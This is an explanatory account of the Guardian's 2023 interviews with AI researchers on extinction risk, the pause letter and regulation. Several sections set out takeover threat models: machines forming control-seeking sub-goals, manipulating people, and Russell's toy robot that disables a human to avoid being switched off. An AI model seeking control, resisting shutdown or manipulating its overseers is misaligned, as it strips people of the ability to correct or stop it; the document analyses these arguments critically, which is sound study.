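# The Guardian's 2023 interviews with AI safety researchers and advocates

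## The speakers, the events of 2023 and the kinds of article

In 2023 the Guardian, a British daily newspaper, interviewed several prominent figures in artificial intelligence (AI) who were warning about advanced forms of it. Geoffrey Hinton spoke to the paper in May, Stuart Russell in July, Max Tegmark in September and Demis Hassabis in October. Yoshua Bengio, who was often named alongside Hinton in that year's coverage, had a much smaller presence in the paper. The subjects included extinction risk (the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans), loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system), regulation and, in one case, schools. This account relies on other outlets' reports of the interviews and on the speakers' own documents, not on the Guardian's own pages.

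### The five speakers

Hinton, who was 75 when he gave his interview, began working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972. Neural networks are mathematical models, loosely based on the brain, that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer has written. In 1986 he co-wrote the paper that popularised backpropagation, an algorithm for training them, and in 2012 he and two students in Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition network that marked a breakthrough for the approach. Google bought the three men's company for $44 million in 2013, according to Royle's (2023) Fortune article, *'Godfather of A.I.' says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*. Hinton then divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for a decade. The 2023 reports describe him only as a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, because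 he did not win his Nobel Prize in Physics until 2024.

Bengio shared that award with him and Yann LeCun in 2018, and the press began calling the three the "godfathers" of AI. The Journal of Democracy's *Yoshua Bengio* lists him as a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He came late to the warnings about AI, and in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that he had long thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. After some months with ChatGPT and its successor, he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

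Russell had been making the case for longer. He is a British professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook. He also directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as SWI swissinfo.ch's *'In 2023 governments woke up to the realities of AI'* notes. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* describes the danger of machines that do not behave as humans intend. Bengio read it before publication and followed the argument, but by his own account he still believed that AI research was on a good course.

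Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, an interview for Semafor, credits him with helping to lead the year's best-known campaign, the call for a pause in training. Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was the only one of the five then running a company laboratory, so any rule he asked for would bind his own firm as well as its rivals. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that he too won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

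### From GPT-4 to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in mid-March 2023. On 22 March, Tegmark's institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter). It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It warned that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build ever stronger systems that not even their makers could "understand, predict or reliably control". The dangers it named included machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs and a society-wide loss of control. It also called for independent audits before large training runs, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public funding for safety research. To set the threshold, the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for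 a system's power.

Bengio, Russell and Tegmark signed the letter, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. After six months it had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, which also concedes that "a pause never materialized". Tegmark still counted the letter a success. Others had objected from the start, for opposing reasons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Timnit Gebru, who researches the social harms of AI, thought it focused on a science-fiction scenario at the expense of present problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could end humanity, wanted an indefinite halt.

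Hinton, the most famous convert of the spring, did not sign. He left Google in April, and the New York Times broke the news on 1 May. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he gave his age as one reason for leaving and called the company "very responsible". He also told the BBC at the time that he did not think development should stop, and that if Americans stopped, China would gain a big lead.

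All five men did sign the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed something this short, and the center hoped it would make such worries easier to voice. Altman signed, and so did Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The sentence gives no probability or date and asks for no particular policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. Some commentators suspected the company signatories of seeking publicity, or rules that would suit them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully".

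Sunak's government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site, on 1 and 2 November. It invited China, as the Future of Life Institute had urged. Joe Biden, then the US president, had issued an executive order on AI days earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reports that the summit ended with a consensus statement, a new panel of experts to study the risks and a promise to meet again in six months. Britain, the United States and Singapore announced national AI safety bodies at around the same time.

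### What the Guardian published

Independent reports and the speakers' own organisations confirm that most of the articles below were published. Where a date comes from another outlet's report, the Guardian article appeared on or before that date.

- **By 4 May, Hinton.** Royle's article carries that date. So does an update by The Decoder (2023), a technology news site, which placed the Guardian material above its older summary of the New York Times interview and so kept the two sets of remarks apart.
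- **By 7 July, Russell.** Business Insider's *The popularity of AI could spark 'reasonable' fears* (2023) reports an interview he gave the paper before speaking at a United Nations summit in Geneva. Its subject was AI in schools.
- **7 July, a feature.** Several researchers described how AI might destroy the world.
- **Around 22 September, Tegmark.** He spoke to the paper for the pause letter's six-month mark, as his institute's newsletter confirms. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reports what he said.
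- **October, Tegmark again.** The Future of Life Institute's *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety* mentions that the paper quoted him on the "race to the bottom", meaning competition in which each company cuts caution because its rivals might. The newsletter does not call this an interview. The Decoder had already attributed the same phrase to him in September, so the October article may have reused an old quotation.
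- **About 24 October, Hassabis.** DailyAI's *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) has his remarks on that day. Das (2023), in *Google UK's Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat*, a Firstpost article from three days later, identifies the source as an interview with the Guardian.

No report of a long Guardian interview with Bengio in 2023 has been found. The only trace is a remark that *Yoshua Bengio*, Improve the News' page of collected quotations, credits to the Guardian and dates 6 December 2023. In it he puts his timeline for losing control of AI at "five years at least, maybe 20". His August essay gives similar numbers, but for the arrival of human-level AI. Without the original article, it is impossible to tell whether he was speaking to a Guardian reporter.

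### Interviews, features and borrowed quotations

How much a quotation can prove depends on how the paper obtained it. When a newspaper conducts its own interview, the reporter chooses the questions and can press for a reason or a number, and the speaker has room to qualify their answers. The interviews with Hinton, Russell (on schools), Tegmark (in September) and Hassabis were of this kind. The topic still limits what an interview can prove. Russell's July interview was about teaching, so it is poor evidence of what he thought about extinction. He discussed regulation with SWI swissinfo.ch that same week.

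A feature built from short statements gives each contributor a few paragraphs on a theme the editors have picked. Someone who agrees to describe how AI might destroy the world is offering a scenario without estimating its likelihood, so five such contributions do not amount to five forecasts.

Newspapers also report interviews that other newspapers conducted. In May 2023 the Guardian reported criticism of British ministers that Russell had made in an interview with The Times. Freeman (2023), in *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against 'existential threat'*, reported it for The Independent on 13 May and named The Times as the source. Russell complained of a gap between officials and ministers. He said the Foreign Office had consulted widely and concluded that loss of control was a "plausible and extremely high-significance outcome". The government then published a regulatory approach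 that, he said, treated AI like car-making.

Russell argued that a system similar to ChatGPT could form part of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and that nobody would be able to control it. One reason he gave was that training a machine to imitate human behaviour amounts to training it to have human-like goals and pursue them. Rebuilding the foundations of AI to avoid this, he said, would take "time that we may not have". He advised anyone who could not explain how people would keep power over more powerful entities forever to "stop doing the research". He acknowledged that politicians were beginning to take notice. The Guardian and The Independent both took these remarks from a single interview in The Times, and the only source for the Foreign Office's view was Russell's own account.

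Other outlets' reports of what people told the Guardian introduce further errors. Royle describes the pause letter as a call for a six-month ban on "any A.I. developments", but it covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Das calls Hassabis Google's head of AI "in the UK", though he ran all of Google DeepMind. Direct quotations in these reports tend to be more accurate than paraphrases, so they are safer to rely on.

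### When the headline says more than the speaker

Headlines are even riskier to rely on. Business Insider headlined its article on the schools interview with the claim that AI could raise "reasonable" fears of schools employing fewer teachers, or none. Russell did say this, but he was describing what teachers and their unions might fear. When Fox News asked him about it, he answered that he did not "necessarily" expect such an outcome, and that he would gladly hire 25% more teachers if that, together with AI tutors, doubled the quality of education. The headline is accurate about the fear, but a hurried reader would take it for his forecast.

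On 31 May, the day after the Statement on AI Risk, the BBC's website ran an article whose title Bengio later rejected, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*. The text repeats the claim in the reporter's words and then quotes him: "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". Just before that, he calls the situation "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people inside the field.

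In his August essay, Bengio wrote that the headline was "a statement I never made", to the BBC or to anyone else. He wrote that he had actually said the sentence about emotional challenge, which he gives at greater length than the BBC did. The longer version also refers to people who have built a career and an identity around doing something good for society. He explained that he had meant he was reconsidering whether the race towards human-level AI fitted his values. He does not mention the words "You could say I feel lost" in the essay.

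The BBC had printed those words as direct speech, and its headline was still in place in a version of the article from at least two weeks later. The two accounts can be reconciled if Bengio was denying only the headline's full claim. The BBC, not Bengio in the quotation, connected "lost" to his life's work, and "you could say" sounds as if he was accepting a description more than offering one. If he was denying the word itself, then one of the two accounts is wrong, and it would take the recording to show which. The BBC was only partly right when it wrote elsewhere in the article that Hinton had signed "the same warnings" as Bengio, since Hinton signed the Statement but not the pause letter.

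Other outlets took the phrase further. In *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, published by Fortune the same day, Pringle (2023) turned "lost" into "regrets over his life's work". Bengio comes close to regret in places in his essay, where he calls himself "wrong and short-sighted" for ignoring the harmful uses of his research. In late August he told TIME, in *Yoshua Bengio*, how hard it was to realise that what he had been working for "may actually be catastrophic", which is not far from the BBC's headline in May.

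## What Hinton said about timelines and loss of control

### The interview of May 2023

Hinton told the Guardian that the senator Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House had all contacted him since his resignation. Royle reports that requests to talk were arriving every two minutes. Hinton did not expect to agree with everyone who asked. He supposed the US defence department would consider itself the only safe hands for AI, and pointed out that it was also the only group to have used nuclear weapons. PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), an interview dated 9 May, supports the claim about Sanders. In it, Hinton said he had spoken to Sanders the week before about treating fake videos like counterfeit money, with ten years in prison for makers who failed to label them.

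Hinton told the Guardian that Google, his former employer, was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but that the law obliged it to serve its shareholders, which was "a very different thing" from serving everybody. He called himself a socialist and objected to private ownership of "the means of computation". His complaint was more about competition than about Google. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), published in the British weekly the Spectator, reports him saying that Google held back its chatbots for as long as it led the field, but lost that freedom once OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft.

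Hinton had no solution. With climate change, he said, people could just stop burning carbon, but he saw nothing so simple for AI. The Decoder adds that he worried about authoritarian governments using AI to destroy truth and manipulate elections. He doubted that Americans, who could not even agree to stop selling assault rifles to private citizens, were well placed to respond.

Hinton was "not that optimistic" because he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one. In the same week he gave Lazarus one exception, a mother and her baby, but thought it a poor guide to AI because evolution has made mothers unable to bear a baby's crying and the gap in intelligence is fairly small. Yann LeCun, the third "godfather", had suggested another exception in a public online exchange in 2019, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio,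 Zador, and More* reproduces. He argued that laws already restrain corporations and governments, which are superhuman in a sense, though he admitted that this sometimes fails. The comparison with AI is limited, because corporations consist of people, whom a court can fine or imprison. But people have never before designed the more intelligent party, so the lack of past examples that Hinton cited is weak evidence about whether they could design one that accepts control.

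Hinton later built on the exception. By the end of 2025 he was arguing that maternal instincts were the key to preventing an AI takeover, according to Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025). Shein's *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* notes that he conceded the idea was still theoretical.

### The estimate he dropped

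Hinton had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. The best-attested wording, "30 to 50 years or even longer away", comes from his New York Times interview, which both The Decoder and AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quote. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, attributes a different sentence to the Guardian, in which he says that he had expected "plenty of time: 30 to 50 years". The wording differs enough that he may well have given the figure to both newspapers. But neither Royle nor The Decoder reports it from the Guardian interview, and CryptoPotato mixes that interview with other material, so the Times version is safer to cite.

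The figure of 30 to 50 years was how far off Hinton used to think such machines were. The Decoder misreads it as the size of his error in a subheading that says he believes he misjudged the speed of AI "by 30 to 50 years". Neither quotation includes a new date.

Hinton gave Lazarus a timeline of "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". He was vaguer with the BBC. Taylor (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'* for Fortune, reports him saying that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but "they soon may be". A week later he told PBS that predicting the future was like looking into fog, where a person can see clearly for 100 yards but not at all at 200, and he put that limit at about five years. The range he gave Lazarus matches the one Bengio gave that August, but Hinton did not attach a level of confidence to it.

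### Why he changed his mind

Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than anything he was building. He expected computer models to improve as they became more like brains. He gave PBS three reasons for giving up that view.

One was PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long used as a test of understanding. Another was a comparison of sizes. A system like ChatGPT had about a trillion connections between its artificial neurons, a hundredth of the roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it knew far more facts. The machine may therefore have a better way of getting information into its connections. His estimates of how much more it knew than a person were impressions rather than measurements. He said hundreds of times as much in the MIT Technology Review interview that AI Business quotes,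 a thousand times at a conference that Brown covered for MIT's business school in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and thousands of times on PBS.

The way digital models share what they learn finally convinced Hinton. A neural network stores its knowledge in weights, numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Engineers can load the same network, with the same weights, onto 10,000 computers and give each copy different data. Each copy calculates how its weights should change. The computers then average those changes and apply the result to every copy, so each copy learns from all the data after seeing only a ten-thousandth of it. In interviews Hinton called this copying weights. His abstract for a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), describes it more precisely as averaging the changes.

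People cannot copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same connections and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the student has to adjust their own brain until it gives similar answers. Hinton granted that the brain is more energy-efficient, running on about 30 watts. But a person's knowledge dies with them, while a network's weights can be loaded onto a new machine.

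Hinton told PBS that machines can exchange trillions of bits a second by sharing weights, while people exchange only hundreds of bits a second in sentences. With round values of one trillion and 100, the ratio is ten billion to one. If each of ChatGPT's trillion weights takes up 16 bits, a common format, the whole set comes to 16 trillion bits. Machines could share that in 16 seconds, while a person speaking at 100 bits a second would need about 5,000 years.

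That ratio measures data, and the gap in useful knowledge is probably much smaller. A good sentence leaves out what the listener already knows, while a full set of weights includes much that barely changed since the last exchange. The method also needs identical copies, so two companies' models with different designs cannot average their weights and would have to learn from each other's outputs, much as people do. The sharing happens in training, so a finished chatbot with fixed weights does not pass one user's remarks on to all the others.

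Even without those limits, the argument is about acquiring knowledge, and an agent also needs to reason and plan. Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 was worse than a person at reasoning, though he expected quick improvement. On PBS, he answered people who dismissed chatbots as autocomplete by saying that really good autocomplete requires understanding what someone is saying. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed with Hinton about where language models were leading. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he called them an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines and said that making them bigger would not produce human intelligence.

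### From ability to danger

Hinton used sub-goals to explain how a more capable machine could become dangerous. A sub-goal is an intermediate aim that a system sets for itself on the way to the goal it was given. He told Lazarus that people will let machines form sub-goals because it makes them efficient, and that gaining control is a good sub-goal for nearly any purpose. He gave the example of a baby in a highchair who learns to control his mother by repeatedly dropping a spoon so that she will pick it up. A machine that learned to seek control would not need a body, because it could persuade people to act for it.

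The step about sub-goals has the most support. Brown notes that some versions of the technology could already create them in 2023, and AI Business names two experimental programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, that chained a chatbot's outputs into simple tasks. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which a user states an objective, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries it out and feeds back the results. On the BBC, Hinton described a worst case in which a "bad actor" such as Vladimir Putin gave robots the ability to create sub-goals, but he told Lazarus that people would "inevitably" do it, which is more worrying because it doesn't require a bad actor.

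Philosophers call the next step instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as staying in operation or having resources, help with almost any final goal. Tarsney used a mathematical model to test whether an agent with randomly drawn goals, which always picks the option with the best expected result, would usually choose power. He concluded that the claim holds "at least an element of truth" but may predict little, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For instance, an agent choosing between a fortune and a seat in government might prefer either. The prediction is stronger when the agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful whatever the agent wants. Hinton feared this situation, but it assumes that the machine is already very capable.

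In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore seek it, and that they would seek it to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He objects that the first claim is not enough to establish the others. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Hinton's argument, as he put it to interviewers, establishes the first claim and then assumes much of the rest. At the conference Brown covered, Hinton said people would be in trouble "if these things get carried away with getting more control", but Thorstad's objection raises the question of why they would.

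Thorstad thinks that modern language models understand human values too well to pursue a goal at any cost. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do with real power, and Thorstad notes that a machine planning to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it.

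Persuasion is the least developed step in Hinton's argument. He told the same conference that models would learn manipulation from novels and from Machiavelli, and that a manipulator can invade a building in Washington without going there. The Washington example shows that words can move a crowd, but not that a machine could reliably steer people who are on their guard. He told the Guardian that people should imagine something as far above them as they are above a frog, and that keeping it off the internet would not help while it could still talk to them. The frog comparison makes the gap vivid but doesn't illustrate persuasion well, because people control frogs with their hands, not by talking to them.

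Hinton also gave Lazarus an argument that did not rest on sub-goals alone. If several AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems that match people across most intellectual tasks) competed, he said, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and being nice to humans might not help it. This argument depends on machines controlling their own copying. As long as companies decide which models to run, selection favours the ones that customers will pay for.

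### LeCun's objection

LeCun answered Hinton within days. He told MIT Technology Review that he "completely" disagreed that machines would dominate people merely by being smarter, and that the most dominating humans are not the smartest, AI Business reports. Later that year, he told TIME that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans are clever but lack it. He argued that this desire came from evolution in people, so engineers could simply leave it out of machines.

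This is a good reply to the view LeCun attributed to Hinton, that a more intelligent entity will "want to take over the world", but the sub-goal argument does not depend on AI wanting that. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* observed that people have no instinct to poison ants and mostly do not enjoy it, yet do it effectively when ants get into the house.

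Russell had made the same point to LeCun in the 2019 exchange, with a toy model. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. There is some chance, *p*, that a nearby human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. So the robot presses the button however small *p* is, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct.

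LeCun accepted the logic but rejected the premise that anyone would build such a robot. He said designers would add safeguards to its objective, just as carmakers fit brakes. This works in the toy model. With a penalty *c* for disabling the human, pressing the button yields 1 − *c*, and the robot holds back whenever *c* is greater than *p*. But LeCun's co-author Tony Zador then suggested that a powerful enough robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. The penalty does not cover that, because each safeguard deals only with the harms its designers thought of. Russell replied that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could switch off.

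By the end, the two sides disagreed more about engineering than about machine psychology. LeCun expected designers to correct bad objectives as problems appeared, and cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks. Russell took the same case as proof that a powerful company had deployed the wrong objective. Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not. Hinton's 2023 interviews add little on this point because he rarely discussed specific safeguards.

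### What he told other interviewers

Hinton's weight-sharing argument and his fear that machines will seek control appear in nearly the same form in his BBC, Spectator and PBS interviews. His tone varied more. He told Lazarus there was a "significant chance" of AI wiping out humanity, and told the Guardian he was not that optimistic, but he told PBS it would be foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, published in June, he said people might be able to keep smarter machines benevolent and more concerned for humans than for themselves, "but maybe not".

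Hinton first declined when Lazarus pressed him for a probability. He then said, in what he called a "very sloppy" summary of Pascal, that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50 per cent. That figure reflects ignorance and should not count as a forecast, because it would change if one divided the outcomes differently, say into extinction, a lesser disaster and no disaster.

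Reports also conflict on whether Hinton regrets his work. Royle writes that he regrets his life's work, while The Decoder, following the New York Times, writes that part of him does. Hinton told Lazarus that he did not really have regrets and that deciding to work on AI had been wise at the time.

Hinton was firmest about a pause, which he told Reuters was "utterly unrealistic" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). He told Lazarus that there was no chance of one because China would not stop, and told PBS that AI was too useful in medicine, materials and weather forecasting for anyone to halt it. But he also said on PBS that the pause letter might have been a sensible way to get attention. AI Business reports that he did not sign it partly because he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly before he resigned.

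Hinton wavered on whether a halt would be desirable. He told the New York Times that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. He told the conference audience that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it. But on 5 May he wrote on Twitter that development should continue because the possible benefits were so great, and that comparable resources should go into safety. He told PBS that about 99% of the money was going into building the systems and 1% into work on their dangers, and that the split should be more like 50-50.

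Hinton also expected countries to cooperate against a takeover, as the Cold War powers had cooperated to avoid nuclear war, because none of them would want to lose control to a superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his certainty that China would refuse to pause. Both could be true only if governments can share methods of control while still racing to build the machines, and he did not explain how that would work.

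## What Tegmark, Russell and Hassabis said about regulation

### Tegmark and the race to the bottom

Hinton thought nobody would agree to a pause in AI development. According to The Decoder, Tegmark, who had campaigned for one, told the Guardian in September 2023 that companies had kept going because competition between them was so intense. He wanted them to stop making models more powerful until those models could meet "agreed-upon safety standards". He said that agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause".

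The pause letter had proposed a halt of at least six months. A halt that lasts until models meet a standard could end within weeks if the standard is easy, or continue indefinitely if nobody knows how to meet it.

An example from game theory shows how a race to the bottom can trap companies that would all like to pause. Companies A and B each decide whether to pause or continue. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for that company.

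| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too, but 4 by continuing and taking B's customers. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and so does B. Both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if they both paused. An open letter can persuade executives that a joint pause would be best, but it doesn't change the payoffs that lead each company to continue.

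A law can change these payoffs by fining any company that continues. If the fine is worth *F* points, continuing yields 4 − *F* against a rival that pauses and 1 − *F* against one that continues, so pausing is better in both cases when *F* is greater than 1. The law also needs inspectors. If they catch a violator only one time in four, the fine has to be worth more than 4 points to have the same effect. If they never catch anyone, the law works no better than the letter.

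OpenAI later said it had paused alone "at a real competitive cost" when it stopped training its most capable models in September 2026. Constantin (2026) quotes the phrase in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, an article for The Next Web.

The example assumes that a company gains by continuing alone. Executives who believed that unsafe AI might kill them too would expect to gain less. If continuing alone were worth 2 points instead of 4, each company would prefer to pause if it trusted the other to pause too, and inspections might be enough without a fine. Tegmark described both situations to Albergotti in his Semafor interview that same week. He compared the companies to drivers racing through fog towards a cliff because there is a lot of money just off the edge. He thought governments had better reasons to cooperate, since an out-of-control superintelligence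 would kill Americans and Chinese alike.

He also told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause, though the letter had asked for one six months earlier. His main aim had been to let people voice their worries without being branded "Luddite scaremongers", and by that measure the letter had worked. Russell had stated a similar aim in the spring, which suggests that this was not just a convenient explanation after the fact. In an op-ed quoted by Fox News, Russell said he had signed in the hope of at least starting "a serious and focused conversation" about safeguards.

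### Tegmark's standards, and his case against open models

Tegmark told Albergotti that AI needed an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that must approve a medicine before a company can sell it. Countries would set up their own agencies first and an international one later. Albergotti objected that a dangerous system would already exist by the time anyone tested it. Tegmark answered that governments also control dangerous research, such as work on deadlier strains of bird flu, long before there is a product. Albergotti said that there had still been a lab leak, apparently meaning the disputed theory about the origin of Covid-19. Tegmark took this as a reason for stronger rules.

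He also suggested that governments could monitor the huge clusters of chips that companies use for training, which draw enough power to be detectable from space, and require chip suppliers to identify their big customers. Governments could also make developers legally liable for mass harm. He conceded that a lawsuit would be useless after human extinction, but he expected liability for smaller disasters to make companies more careful.

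Tegmark recognised that monitoring chips becomes less effective as models become more efficient. He compared small, powerful models to nuclear bombs that fit in a suitcase, and pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine with similar abilities might not always need a data centre. If he was right, chip controls would only be a temporary measure.

Albergotti also asked how a Western pause could bind China. Tegmark thought lobbyists exaggerated this problem to block regulation. He said China had cracked down on its technology companies harder than America had because the Communist Party was terrified that one of them might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. That fear gives China a reason to control its own companies, but China might not slow down if the party believed it could control the technology.

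Tegmark told the Guardian that open models also needed strict control, and compared sharing them to distributing blueprints for biological weapons. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone can copy them, train away the safeguards and run the modified model. Enforcing rules on open models is harder than fining two companies, because a regulator cannot find everyone who has downloaded the weights.

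The strength of the comparison depends on how much a model helps someone trying to make a weapon, and the evidence on this was thin in 2023. In *Written Testimony* for a US Senate subcommittee that July, Russell cited an experiment in which chatbots took less than an hour to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and explain how to obtain them. The passage he quoted does not compare this with what the students could have found using a search engine. Open models also have a benefit that weapon blueprints lack, because independent researchers can study them for flaws.

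### Russell on schools, and what he told the Senate

Russell's Guardian interview in July 2023 was mainly about AI tutors. Fox News reports that he called education the biggest benefit to expect in the next few years and thought AI might give every child in the world a fairly good education by the end of the decade. He was less sure that a tutor would be enough, because nobody had done the experiments and children also need motivation and practice in working together. Fox News adds that he saw a risk of indoctrination, while Business Insider focuses on teachers' jobs. Neither outlet reports that he discussed extinction or loss of control with the Guardian.

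Russell told the senators in his testimony that nobody yet knew how to write a rule that would ban only the systems that might end humanity. He also said that AI had no accepted safe design that a law could require, whereas nuclear power stations did. He proposed basic requirements that every system would have to meet before release, but acknowledged that a system could meet them all and still do harm.

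Developers would need a licence and would have to register their hardware, software and possibly large training runs. Russell did not think this would be much of a burden. An American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, he said, and about 50,000 new restaurants open every year. Developers would also have to show that their systems met the requirements, and Russell accepted that some might be unable to do so.

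He wanted regulators to take a system off the market immediately if it copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or helped anyone make biological or chemical weapons. Every developer would also need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies, and would have to do so if, for example, the system began to replicate.

Russell included defamation in a plan to prevent extinction because he thought such rules would force developers to learn how to make their systems predictable, which they would also need to do to prevent worse harms. Applied strictly, the defamation rule might have removed every leading chatbot from the market in 2023. Russell described ChatGPT falsely accusing a law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of paying bribes, and he said that training with human feedback made bad answers rarer without eliminating them. His rules could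 therefore have led to the kind of pause that Tegmark expected from agreed standards.

At the CogX festival in London in September, Russell said that a developer whose system crossed one of these lines should lose 10% of its annual revenue and its place on the market, according to Taylor's (2023) Fortune article, *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*. He said this would put "the existential risk on the company".

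In the payoff example, the fine works only if it outweighs the gain from continuing. A fine of ten per cent of revenue is large for an established company but almost nothing for a start-up that has not begun to sell anything. It is also small compared with the potential gain. In his testimony, Russell valued the economic benefits of general-purpose AI at about $14 quadrillion. A company that expected to capture a thousandth of that would stand to gain $14 trillion, so losing a tenth of one year's revenue would hardly deter it. Losing the right to sell would be a stronger deterrent because it would threaten that gain.

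Also at CogX, Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned that laws are often out of date by the time they pass and that too many of them could leave Britain dependent on China. David van Weel, a NATO official who wanted regulation quickly, thought that rules based on the AI of 2023 would be obsolete in two years. Russell had partly addressed the problem of outdated laws in July, when he asked Congress for a new agency that could write rules itself. He pointed out that the European Union had needed to add a whole section on language models to its AI Act because the first drafts had not anticipated them. A ban on a behaviour such as self-replication also stays relevant longer than a ban on a particular technology. These measures don't resolve Younger's worry about China, because an American agency cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from building a product,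 only keep that product out of America.

Russell suggested using hardware to stop people who would ignore the law. Very few factories can make advanced chips, so governments could require chips that only run programs with a valid signature from an authorised developer. Eventually, each program could carry a mathematical proof that it is safe, which the chip would check. The Decoder notes that Tegmark had recently made a related proposal with the researcher Steve Omohundro. Both ideas require a mathematical definition of "safe", and Russell had just told the senators that nobody could yet define the dangerous systems.

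### Hassabis and the climate comparison

Hassabis told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He said countries had taken too long to coordinate a response to global warming, were living with the consequences, and must not delay as long with AI. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reports that he wanted to begin with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Das adds that Hassabis worried about a superintelligent system going rogue and about the use of AI to make biological weapons.

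Governments set up the IPCC in 1988. Its scientists assess published research rather than conducting new studies for the panel, and government delegates approve the summaries line by line, which makes it hard for those governments to dispute the findings later. But the panel cannot limit emissions, inspect power stations or punish countries. It had existed for 35 years when Hassabis complained about the slow response to climate change, so his comparison shows that agreement on the science does not guarantee action.

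A similar panel for AI would have further difficulties. The IPCC publishes a full set of reports every six or seven years, but in 2023 companies were replacing their best AI models within months. Those companies also hold much of the important evidence about AI, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

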